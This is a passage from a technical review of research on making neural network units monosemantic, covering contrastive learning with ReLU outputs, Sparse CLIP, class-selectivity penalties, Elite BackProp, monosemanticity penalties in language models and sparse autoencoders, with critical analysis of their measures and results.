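Weak activations don't explain all of the mixing either. Cui and colleagues' entropy measure gives strong activations more weight, and by that measure an average output on ImageNet-100 was as mixed as one whose activation is spread evenly over 27 classes. An output can have coherent top images and a low class score because it can respond most strongly to one class while most of its total activation falls on other classes. Some of these outputs may also respond to a feature that many classes share, such as fur, which class labels cannot reveal.

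Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether purer outputs make a network more robust. They froze the trained networks, fitted linear classifiers on top and replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. With clean labels on ImageNet-100, the ordinary and non-negative versions were both 66.8% accurate. When 90% of the labels were wrong, the ordinary version was 34.5% accurate and the non-negative one 48.1%. On CIFAR-100, the non-negative version also did much better with noisy labels (45.0% against 35.4%), but it was 1.8 points worse with clean ones. When the test images contained strong random noise, the non-negative version had a smaller advantage of about four points.

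The benefit seems real, but purity may not be the cause. The ReLU makes the outputs both sparser and purer, and a classifier that receives few active inputs per image may be less able to memorise wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the most active output tended to be purer for images the classifier got right. This is a correlation, and images of distinctive objects might well be easier to classify and also activate purer outputs.

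Their theoretical argument is weaker. It concerns two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label that says which of them is larger. A monosemantic unit reports $x_1$ and a polysemantic one reports $x_1 - x_2$. They prove that the monosemantic unit separates the noisy classes better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, where separation means

$$J = \frac{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

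with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation in each class. But $J$ depends on units of measurement. Doubling every activation halves it, though the classes are exactly as easy to tell apart as before. In this example, the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ is the correct label whenever the two features differ, and as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a classifier with enough data will find that rule.

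### Shared backgrounds

Cui and colleagues found that the outputs least specific to any class fired for backgrounds such as grass and water. They attribute this to the contrastive loss, which pulls such outputs in opposite directions. As a remedy, they add a small network, the gate, that selects which outputs to switch off for each image before the loss compares that image with others.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
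|---|---|---|---|
| Class consistency, ReLU only | 53.8% | 9.9% | 14.9% |
| Class consistency, ReLU and gate | 56.5% | 22.0% | 36.1% |
| Equivalent number of classes, ReLU only | 3.0 | 27 | 27 |
| Equivalent number of classes, ReLU and gate | 2.7 | 15 | 8 |

The last two rows express the strength-weighted entropy as the number of equally active classes that would produce it. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

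The size of the gain on ImageNet-100 depends on the settings. With 4,096 outputs instead of 2,048, consistency was 24.9% with the gate and rose to 17.6% without it. Using a three-layer gate instead of a two-layer one gave 26.4%, and a one-layer gate gave 40.9%. In a larger backbone, ResNet-50, the gate raised consistency from 6.4% to 13.4%. The gate helped in all these cases, but the headline gain of 142% comes from the best of the five widths that Cui and colleagues tried. Without the gate, consistency rose steadily with width, from 6.7% at 256 outputs, which fits the idea that outputs share features partly because there are too few outputs.

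Cui and colleagues say that the gate works through sparsity. A penalty pulls the probability that each gate is open towards a target $\rho$, and they prove that the gate for a very common feature will close because the benefit of keeping it open is smaller than the penalty for doing so, $\log(1/\rho)$. The proof leaves out the penalty for closing it, $\log(1/(1-\rho))$. On the CIFAR datasets $\rho$ is 0.8, so the penalty is 0.22 for an open gate and 1.61 for a closed one, which favours open gates.

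The experiments also contradict the explanation that the gate works because of stronger pressure towards sparsity. When Cui and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.4 or lower on CIFAR-100, values that do favour closed gates, consistency was between 5.7% and 7.1%, worse than with no gate. At 0.5 or above, it was between 17.9% and 22.0%.

They also tried TopK in place of the gate, and it made little difference. But this barely tested TopK, because they set $K$ to the same share $\rho$ of the outputs, which was 60% to 80%. If only about a tenth of the outputs are active on each image, as in Wang and colleagues' networks, a limit that high almost never has any effect.

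Class consistency is also an imperfect measure of interpretability, because a single visual feature, such as blue sky, can appear in images of many classes. One of the outputs that the gate often switches off responds to grid patterns, which appear in cages, window screens and keyboards. The gate seems to preserve the information itself, since a linear classifier could still tell the backgrounds of bird photographs apart with 93.4% accuracy, the same as without the gate.

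### A much wider output layer for CLIP

The same change works on a far larger scale. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) added a ReLU to CLIP's final layer and widened that layer 72-fold, from 768 outputs to 55,296. They trained the model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, in two versions with different upper limits on the temperature setting. In the sparser version, about 0.5% of the outputs are active on a typical image.

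In small trial runs, adding the ReLU without extra width made the model less accurate, and adding extra width without the ReLU left every output active and brought no improvement. Qin and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty and TopK with 512 active outputs. Both made the outputs very sparse from the start of training and led to much lower accuracy than the ReLU, which made them sparse gradually. They suspect that early sparsity limits what the model can learn. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' L1 penalty produced almost no zeros, so the effect of such a penalty evidently depends on its strength and the rest of the set-up.

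The two large models classified images about as well as an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data. They averaged 75.6% and 75.1% on six standard tests, and CLIP averaged 75.1%. They were consistently worse at finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The sparser model's top-ranked caption was correct 57.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for CLIP, and its top-ranked image was correct 41.8% of the time, compared with 45.5%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often mention several things. If they are right, the output layer would be easier to interpret partly because it represents fewer of the things in a picture.

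The interpretability score for an output is the average similarity, measured with OpenAI's original CLIP, among all the images that activate it above a very low threshold. This is a demanding test because weak activations count as much as strong ones. An output that fired on every image would score the average similarity of the whole dataset.

| | ImageNet | 800,000 web images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 0.485 | 0.422 |
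| Sparse CLIP | 0.549 | 0.542 |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 0.559 | 0.557 |

Two images that activate the same output are more alike than two random images, but not by much. These similarity scores are hard to judge because Qin and colleagues do not report a score for a set of images that people agree show one thing.

Because CLIP also reads text, they could name an output by finding which of about 98,600 words activate it most. For most outputs, these words matched the images that activated the output most. One output responds to the word "dog" and to photographs, logos and written text about dogs. Another responds to both dog roses and rose hips. The two look nothing alike, but rose hips are the fruit of roses, so whether the output has one meaning or two depends on what counts as unrelated. Early in training, this output responded to red fruits and various creatures, then mainly to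 rose hips, and only later to the flower. Another output responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and later to David Beckham.

Qin and colleagues also found some causal evidence. They connected the sparser model to a language model that describes images, and changed the sparser model's outputs before the language model wrote its description. Switching off the outputs for the correct label and turning up those for another moved the descriptions towards the new label. This worked best with one or two outputs. When they turned up many at once, the language model often produced abnormally long, broken answers.

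### When labels define the matches

There is little evidence about individual neurons in networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss. Khosla and colleagues studied classification, and Graf and colleagues studied the positions of whole classes in the representation space.

Wang and colleagues ran one relevant experiment, which tested their theory with known latent classes. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made matches by drawing two images with the same label, which turns the method into supervised contrastive learning. Without a ReLU on the outputs, the 50 highest average activations were similar in size. With the ReLU, most of the activity was in ten outputs, the same as the number of classes.

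Wang and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the outputs actually use, and found fewer than ten without the ReLU and about ten with it. Theory predicts roughly these numbers, because the classes should form a simplex without the ReLU, which takes nine dimensions, and lie at right angles with it, which takes ten. Wang and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that the non-negative network is closer to the ideal solution.

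The ten active outputs suggest one output per class, though Wang and colleagues did not report which classes activate each of them. Other published tests of single units after supervised contrastive training are hard to find. Nobody seems to have tested neurons in earlier layers, for example to see whether the loss stops one from responding to both cat faces and car fronts.

There is better evidence that the ReLU is responsible for much of the improvement in class consistency. Zhang and colleagues trained networks contrastively, then fine-tuned them with labels and ordinary cross-entropy, which compares images with classes rather than with one another. After fine-tuning on 20% of the labelled images, the outputs had a class consistency rate of 2.1%. With a ReLU added, the rate was 18.4%, higher than the 12.3% they measured after non-negative contrastive training without labels.

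### Routing each class to its own neurons

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) use labels much more directly in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. They build on Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer with its own objective instead of passing error signals back through the whole network. They leave CLIP unchanged, train a separate three-layer network on its outputs, and interpret the neurons of that network, not CLIP's.

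They divide the neurons of each layer into groups, one for each broad category of image: ten groups for one dataset and about 300 for ImageNet. During training, an image goes only to the group for its category. The objective is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\left(G(x_i + x_j) - \theta_{\text{pos}}\right) - \mathbb{E}\log\sigma\left(\theta_{\text{neg}} - G(x_i + x_k)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are CLIP's outputs for two images in the same category, $x_k$ is its output for an image from another category, and $G$ is the average squared activation of the group. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the two $\theta$s are fixed thresholds. The loss is low when a group is active for two images of its own category added together and inactive for a mixture of categories.

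The loss trains each group to tell pure pairs from mixed pairs, which contain images from other categories. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' argument that a group is never shown other categories and so has to discover distinctions within its own, such as breeds of dog. The loss doesn't reward distinctions within a category, because it depends only on the group's average squared activation. A group in which every neuron responded identically could do as well as one with a neuron for each breed. If neurons do specialise, the cause is probably their different random starting weights.

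They present the method as a way to get monosemantic neurons without any sparsity constraint. It has no sparsity penalty, but its routing uses labels to strictly limit which neurons can be active. With 300 groups, only one neuron in 300 can take part when the network trains on an image.

The neurons do look interpretable. One in the first layer responds to eggnog, one in the second to chains, padlocks, necklaces and other things that fasten or link, and one in the third to scenes with water in the background. To score the neurons, Tang and colleagues found the 20 images that activate each one most and selected the neurons whose top images were most similar according to CLIP. A language model captioned each selected neuron's 20 images and wrote one sentence about what they had in common. Two language models then judged that the sentence applied to 83% and 82% of the captions.

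These scores are very weak evidence about whether the neurons are monosemantic. The judges saw only the images that the sentence was written to describe, so a sentence as vague as "an object in a scene" could have scored 100%. The test included no images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all, and no randomly chosen neurons. Tang and colleagues also did not test CLIP's own neurons, or those of any other method, in the same way. It is unclear how they selected the neurons, because they describe taking the top 20 in each layer, which would be 120 for two three-layer networks, but report results for 430.

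## Penalties that push neurons toward or away from one class or concept

A training loss can include any differentiable measure of a neuron, such as how specific it is to one class or concept. Researchers can then raise or lower specificity and see how the network's performance changes.

### A control for class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, did this for image classifiers. They used the class selectivity index, which compares a neuron's average activation for its preferred class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

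$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon}$$

A neuron here is one channel of a convolutional layer, with its activation averaged over all positions in the image. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The index is 0 if the neuron has the same average activation for every class and 1 if it responds to only one class. The cat neuron with an activation of 0.9 for cats and 0.3 for ten other classes has an index of 0.6/1.2, or 0.5.

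Leavitt and Morcos added the index to the classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha\, \mu_{\text{SI}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{SI}}$ is the index averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over layers, excluding the output layer, whose neurons have to be class-selective. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. The networks were a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and a ResNet-20 and a VGG16-like network trained on CIFAR-10. Each setting was run with 20 random seeds.

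After ordinary training, the ResNet-18 had an average index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With $\alpha = -1$, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With $\alpha = -3$, the index was 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy by increasing amounts. On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy. The ResNet-20's index could fall by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of only about 2%.

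Rewarding selectivity lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was about 25%. A neuron that hardly ever fires can easily have a high selectivity index, but at $\alpha = 0.7$, when accuracy had already dropped, most neurons were still active on at least 80% of inputs, so they had become more class-selective without becoming sparse.

### Why removing neurons could not answer the question

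Most earlier studies set neurons to zero in a finished network, one at a time, and measured how much performance dropped. Several found that selectivity was unrelated to how well a network generalises, or was even associated with worse generalisation, but one that removed many neurons together concluded that selectivity helps. Leavitt and Morcos point out that if several neurons carry the same information, removing one of them does little harm, however important the information is. The other weights were also trained with the neuron present, so removing it can't show whether a network that never learned selective neurons would have done just as well.

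A penalty on class selectivity might only rotate a network's class-selective directions off the neuron axes, where the index would not detect them. Leavitt and Morcos checked this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares representations while ignoring rotations and other invertible linear changes. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than rotate the representation. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective linear combinations of neurons. These became less selective too as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed.

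The penalty's effect depends on when it starts. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, applied the same penalty to a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet. In ordinary training, selectivity rose sharply during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fell in all but the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity from the start made the network significantly worse, while starting at epoch 5 made little difference. Class-selective neurons may therefore help a network learn even if the finished network can do without them. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that these neurons act as crude shortcuts while the network is still close to linear.

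### Selective neurons and interpretable ones

Meta AI (2020), presenting this work to a wider audience, described class-selective neurons as a kind of interpretable neuron. But a high selectivity index doesn't show that a neuron is interpretable. With 100 classes, a neuron that responds equally to cats and cars and to nothing else has an index of 0.98, because the average over the other 99 classes includes 98 zeros.

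Averages also hide how a neuron responds to individual images. A neuron that fires for one cat in twenty and never for anything else has an index of 1. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on AlexNet and found that this index gives misleadingly high estimates. The most selective neurons missed many images of their preferred class, fired for many images of other classes, or both. With 1,000 classes, even a low average response to the other 999 can mean that most of the images that activate a neuron come from those classes.

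Like class purity, the index underrates interpretable neurons that detect a feature shared by several classes. If wheels appear in three of ten classes, equally often in each, a perfect wheel detector has an index of 0.64. A curve detector's index might be near zero, so a moderate penalty could remove cat detectors without affecting curve detectors.

The strongest penalties are harder to explain this way. When the average index is about 0.01, few neurons can respond much more to one class than to the rest, which would rule out wheel detectors as well as car detectors. However, a neuron that does respond much more to one class can still have a low index if all its activations are shifted upward. Adding 3 to all of the cat neuron's activations lowers its index from 0.5 to 0.08 without changing the gap between cats and everything else. The comparison of representations ignores constant shifts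 as well as rotations, so shifts alone can't explain its result, but they may have contributed to the very low index values.

Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy, which showed how much a classifier needs class-selective neurons. They did not test whether the neurons became harder for people to understand.

### A few neurons for each class

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, pushed the other way. They wanted each class to activate only a small group of neurons, its elite. For each class $c$, their method keeps a running total $D^c_j$ of how strongly neuron $j$ has responded to images of that class. The $K$ neurons with the highest totals form the elite, and an image of class $c$ adds this penalty to the loss, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength:

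$$R = \sum_{j\, \notin\, \text{elite}} \frac{D^c_j}{D^c_{(K)}}\, A_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on the image, and $D^c_{(K)}$ is the total of the lowest-ranked elite neuron. This is an L1 penalty whose strength depends on the class. Elite neurons are exempt, a neuron just outside the elite gets almost the full penalty, and one that has hardly ever responded to the class gets almost none. However, the paper's verbal description suggests that the least likely neurons get the largest penalty. Classes can share elite neurons, unlike in label-routed training, where each category has its own group.

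Kasioumis and colleagues applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, with 25 elite neurons per class. They used two small datasets, one with three kinds of road scene and one with six animals. To judge interpretability, they reduced each neuron's activation to on or off and trained a decision tree on these values to imitate the network's classifications. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "highway if neurons A and C are on and B is off".

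| Dataset | Training | Network accuracy | Sparsity | Neurons used in the rules | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scenes | Ordinary | 87.5% | 0.56 | 44 | 82.4% |
| Road scenes | Penalty without classes | 88.9% | 0.93 | 19 | 84.4% |
| Road scenes | Elite BackProp | 89.5% | 0.93 | 12 | 89.9% |
| Animals | Ordinary | 86.5% | 0.45 | 54 | 57.7% |
| Animals | Penalty without classes | 87.9% | 0.73 | 42 | 59.3% |
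| Animals | Elite BackProp | 89.2% | 0.86 | 26 | 72.7% |

Sparsity here means the Hoyer measure, which is 0 if all neurons are equally active and 1 if only one is. The penalty that ignores classes pulls each neuron's average activation toward a fixed low level. On road scenes it made the layer as sparse as Elite BackProp did, but its rules needed more neurons and matched the network less well, so organising sparsity by class seems to help beyond sparsity itself. Elite BackProp did not give the best accuracy on animals, where two other sparsity methods reached about 92%. Even its rules for animals differed from the network's predictions on more than a quarter of images.

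A short rule doesn't show that each neuron in it has a single meaning, since a neuron that responds to both cat faces and cat legs would work perfectly well in a rule about cats. Two examples in the appendix are better evidence. One neuron responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the penalty and only to trees afterwards. Another responded to traffic signs and trees before the penalty and only to signs afterwards. Trees appear in all three classes of road scene, so the first neuron seems to have gained a single meaning without becoming specific to one class. But Kasioumis and colleagues chose these examples for display and did not rate a random sample of neurons.

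Later work has used Elite BackProp for the same purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes how NeSyFOLD, a system that extracts logical rules from image networks, uses it to keep the rule sets small. Some researchers who study language models have been more doubtful. When a commenter on the post *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions* suggested Elite BackProp as related work, one of the post's authors replied that they had never had much confidence in training models to be monosemantic by default.

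In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a learned gate instead of a penalty on activations. During some training epochs, the gate multiplies each neuron's activation in the last convolutional layer by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the image's label, and a sparsity term keeps most of these numbers small. At test time there is no gate. They measured how much information each neuron carries about its most closely related class. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.112 to 0.160 while accuracy stayed at about 92%. On ImageNet, it rose from 0.551 to 0.626, but accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%.

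These drops in accuracy are much smaller than the ones Leavitt and Morcos found when they rewarded selectivity. Liang and colleagues changed only one late layer, but that may not explain the difference, because Leavitt and Morcos report similar results when they restricted their regularization term to the last three layers. The two studies also use different measures of selectivity, so it isn't clear how much more selective each method made the neurons.

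### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

Researchers have disagreed about whether monosemantic neurons limit a language model's performance. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed that large models perform better partly because they have fewer such neurons. (This is a different group from the one that developed non-negative contrastive learning.) They started from an experiment on Pythia, a family of language models built in many sizes for research. Disabling a neuron that responds to French raised the loss on French text less in larger models. But this may be because larger models have more neurons that respond to French. The same kind of redundancy makes it hard to interpret the effect of removing a single neuron in image networks.

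To find monosemantic neurons during training, they needed a measure that works without a list of features. They chose

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation on the current input, and $\bar z$ and $S^2$ are the mean and variance of its activations on earlier inputs. The reasoning is that a monosemantic neuron should be far from its mean only on the rare inputs that contain its feature.

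The score measures how rarely a neuron fires. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when it fires is $(1-p)/p$, which is 99 if $p$ is 1%. The score is the same whether that 1% is all French or an even mixture of French, citations and HTTP requests. If half the text is English, a neuron that responds only to English scores 1.

Wang, Di and colleagues then had to suppress the high-scoring neurons. If the network receives a neuron's mean instead of its real activation, and the real activation was useful, training drives the underlying activation even higher to compensate. They therefore passed the mean to later layers but reversed the gradient, so that any change that would have raised the neuron's activation lowers it instead.

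The gains were small. Suppressing the top-scoring neuron in each batch while fine-tuning BERT raised the average on a set of language tasks from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after tuning the settings. For three sizes of an image classifier, accuracy rose by 0.2, 0.2 and 0 percentage points. Simple replacement without the reversed gradient gave 79.8 on the language tasks and gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0 on images. Yet the paper's own measurements on the largest image model show that simple replacement made neurons slightly more monosemantic. If opposite changes in monosemanticity bring nearly the same benefit on images, the benefit probably comes from something else, such as training the network to cope when a strong neuron is missing. Dropout, a common technique that silences random neurons during training, works in a similar way.

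### The same idea in pretraining

In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) moved to pretraining. They trained Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. The reversed gradient failed, cutting the smallest model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 64.3% to 44.6%. They explain that reversing the gradient assumes neurons have already learned something useful, which is untrue early in pretraining. Their new method adds $\log(z-\bar z)^2$ to the loss for the 2% of activations with the highest scores in two middle layers.

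They also tested the score itself. They took text with known labels, such as its language, and picked the ten neurons whose activations best predicted a label. These neurons scored higher on text with their label than on other text, and higher than randomly chosen neurons did on their own best label. Both results are reassuring, but the first is close to automatic, since a neuron that is far from its mean only on French must have a high score on French. The test gives little evidence on whether, conversely, activations with high scores belong to monosemantic neurons.

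Another measurement in *Learning Towards Emergence* suggests that they often don't. It is the share of suppressed activations that occurred on text without the neuron's most closely related label. With 1% of activations suppressed in the smallest model, this share was 5% for human languages, 22% for sources of text and 67% for programming languages. The paper attributes the high figures to poor labelled datasets. That may well be right, but then those datasets can't validate the score either.

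The penalty acts on the output of a whole transformer block, so its "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates. The paper counts 5,242,880 neurons per layer in the largest model, which is 2,560 residual-stream coordinates multiplied by 2,048 token positions.

Across three question sets, accuracy rose by about 2% on average over the ordinary models. In the largest model, SciQ accuracy went from 79.1% to 81.5%, though dropout reached 81.3%. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four choices, every model scored between 17% and 24%, below chance, so the gains there mean little. On the easier ARC-Easy questions, where the models did much better than chance, the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. Wang, Di and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons act like memorisation, which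 helps on easy tasks and hurts on hard ones, but the results can't support that because scores on the hard set were near chance.

### Decorrelation in preference training

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, replied to the 2023 paper and took the opposite view. They first questioned whether larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons. They measured monosemanticity by multiplying the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector by its bias, a method from earlier work on Pythia. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The two larger GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than the medium one. They concluded that size and monosemanticity are not clearly related, and that models differ in too many other ways for such comparisons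 to be reliable.

Their own measure is doubtful, however. Its justification is a formula for $n$ features spaced evenly around a circle:

$$\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n)-1}$$

The formula describes how crowded a neuron's input is, not how polysemantic the neuron is. Its value falls from 0.33 for three features to −1 for six, and a more negative value is supposed to mean more polysemantic neurons. But a neuron with this bias can respond to one of the features at full strength and stay at zero for that feature's neighbours, which makes it monosemantic for any $n$. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases.

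Yan and colleagues then looked at direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. DPO raised their measure in the early layers of three GPT-2 models. Llama models have no biases, so there they used a different measure, decorrelation, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between activations for different inputs. DPO increased this too. They therefore added a penalty to DPO that encourages it further:

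$$L_{\text{dec}} = \left\| zz^\top - I \right\|_F^2$$

Here $z$ holds the normalised activations, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the double bars with an $F$ mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero when every correlation is zero.

The results were mostly better than with DPO alone. GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' answers met the criteria of three datasets, on toxicity, reframing negative thoughts and sycophancy. For the base version of Llama 2, the scores rose from 44.0 to 56.0 on toxicity, from 45.6 to 53.3 on reframing and from 11.1 to 22.2 on sycophancy. For Llama 3, the gains were 1.0, 5.9 and 4.5 points, in the same order. An L1 penalty on activations usually scored lower, though it scored slightly higher on toxicity for Llama 3 (58.0 against 57.0). The benefit depended heavily on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer differed between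 datasets.

Yan and colleagues also report sparser activations, but they measure sparsity by the variance across neurons, which can be higher for a dense vector than for a sparse one. For example, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, but the first has a variance of 1 and the second 0.75. As evidence of meaning, they list words associated with the most prominent MLP dimensions. In the last layer of the model trained on toxicity data, these include "killed", "attacked" and "injured". They give no such list for a model trained with DPO alone, so this evidence doesn't show that the penalty produced these associations.

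The penalty may help for a reason unrelated to single neurons. DPO tends to overfit small datasets, and Yan and colleagues argue that decorrelation reduces this overfitting by making the model use more varied features. That explanation would apply equally well if each feature were spread over many neurons.

### How far the definitions explain the disagreement

None of these measures checks whether the inputs that activate a neuron have anything in common:

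| Measure | Sign of a monosemantic neuron | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Di and colleagues, both papers | Activation far from the neuron's mean | Rare firing, for any mixture of reasons |
| Yan and colleagues, GPT-2 | High product of weight length and bias | A less crowded input, or just a larger bias |
| Yan and colleagues, Llama | Dissimilar activations for different inputs | Features spread over many neurons at right angles |

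Like a contrastive loss, the last measure ignores rotations, so a model can satisfy both groups at once. Suppose four unrelated inputs produce the activations (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Every pair is at right angles, so the activations are perfectly decorrelated, but every neuron responds to two unrelated inputs. The highest score $\phi$ is 1.5. If each input had its own neuron, decorrelation would be no better, but the highest score would rise to 2.25. Wang, Di and colleagues would therefore count a move from separate neurons to shared ones as successful inhibition, while the measure that Yan and colleagues want to increase would not change.

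The experiments also differ in training and evaluation. One group measured exam-style accuracy after a short pretraining run, while the other measured GPT-3.5's judgments after preference training. A penalty could easily help in one setting and hurt in the other, and neither group tested its penalty in the other's setting.

The papers contradict each other on model size. After Yan and colleagues' critique, *Learning Towards Emergence* compared six Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that neurons' scores on their best label fell as the models grew. This comparison is more systematic than the one it responds to, but each dataset had only nine labels. If a neuron in a large model specialises in something narrower than a language, such as French legal prose, it would score lower on "French" than a neuron that fires on all French text. A model could therefore score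 as less monosemantic because its neurons had become more specific.

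## Sparse autoencoders trained on a network's activations

A penalty that acts while a network learns its task has to work against the task loss. A language model also has a limited number of neurons and trains on cross-entropy, which can favour neurons that respond to several features. A sparse autoencoder avoids both problems. Researchers train the network in the usual way, record the activations of one layer, and then train a second network to reproduce them from a few active units:

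$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Here $x$ is the list of recorded activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU. Each entry of $z$ is one latent. Its column in the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. Some versions replace the L1 penalty with TopK, or with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per input but lets the number vary between inputs.

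Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't change the original network, so the network's neurons stay as polysemantic as they were. But if the autoencoder's latents are polysemantic even with tens of thousands of them and a squared-error loss, sparsity is unlikely to be enough to make neurons monosemantic inside a network, where conditions are harder.

### Gains on CLIP

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues fitted autoencoders to several layers of CLIP's image encoder, with about 20 latents active on each image. CLIP's own units averaged 0.0135 on their image-similarity score, while latents in the last layer averaged 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the autoencoder's type and width. Latents from autoencoders fitted after the eleventh layer averaged only 0.03 to 0.06.

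Extra width explains only part of the gain. In an autoencoder with as many latents as the layer has units, about 90% of the latents scored higher than CLIP's units. Average scores were highest when the autoencoder was about four times as wide as the layer, and fell when it was much wider.

A stricter limit on active latents raised the scores but made the reconstruction worse:

| Active latents per image | Variance reconstructed | Average score | Best score |
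|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The averages are better evidence than the best scores. A unit that fired on a few random images would score about 0.01 on average, the same as a dense unit, so rare firing alone can't produce an average of 0.16. But it can produce extreme scores, because the score of a latent that fires on only two test images is the similarity of those two. The best latents in the widest autoencoders scored 1.00, perhaps only because they fired on near-identical pictures. The worst scores also fell as width increased, from 0.01 to about −0.1, which fits this explanation.

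The comparison also uses a baseline that is easy to beat. The "neurons" that Pach and colleagues took from CLIP are coordinates of the residual stream or of the final output, which have no preferred axes. An autoencoder can learn its own directions, so some of its advantage may come from that freedom rather than from sparsity. A fairer comparison would keep only the 20 strongest CLIP coordinates on each image before scoring them, or start from MLP neurons.

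There is some evidence that latents affect later computation in the way their top images suggest. Pach and colleagues connected an autoencoder to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they turned up a latent that responds to pencils, the poem mentioned more and more attributes of pencils, and finally only pencils.

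They then asked for a one-word description of the white image while increasing each of 1,000 latents, one at a time. The average similarity between the word and the latent's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, images paired with their correct class names averaged 0.283 and random pairs 0.185. These tests force a latent to a high value, so they provide little evidence about its weaker activations.

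### Latents shared between concepts

Latents in language models seem less selective. Fereidouni and colleagues applied their overlap test for four parts of speech to an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. All four still shared over 18% of the most active latents, compared with about 38% of Gemma-2-2B's own coordinates.

The separability score, which measures how well a unit's activation indicates the label, rose from 0.343 to 0.539 for parts of speech and from 0.366 to 0.650 for news topics. An autoencoder with about 65,000 latents reached 0.600 and 0.709, respectively. Units that rarely fire tend to score higher on this measure, so part of the rise may simply reflect less frequent firing.

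More sparsity did not always help. In the first version of the paper, separability on a set of film reviews fell by 18% when the average number of active latents dropped from 116 to 55. On another set of reviews, it fell by 11.5% when the average dropped from 48 to 15. In the revised version, which compares two levels of sparsity at each width, the sparser autoencoder always did better. These results don't necessarily conflict, because every autoencoder in the later comparison had at least 93 active latents on average. More sparsity may improve separability up to a point and then reduce it.

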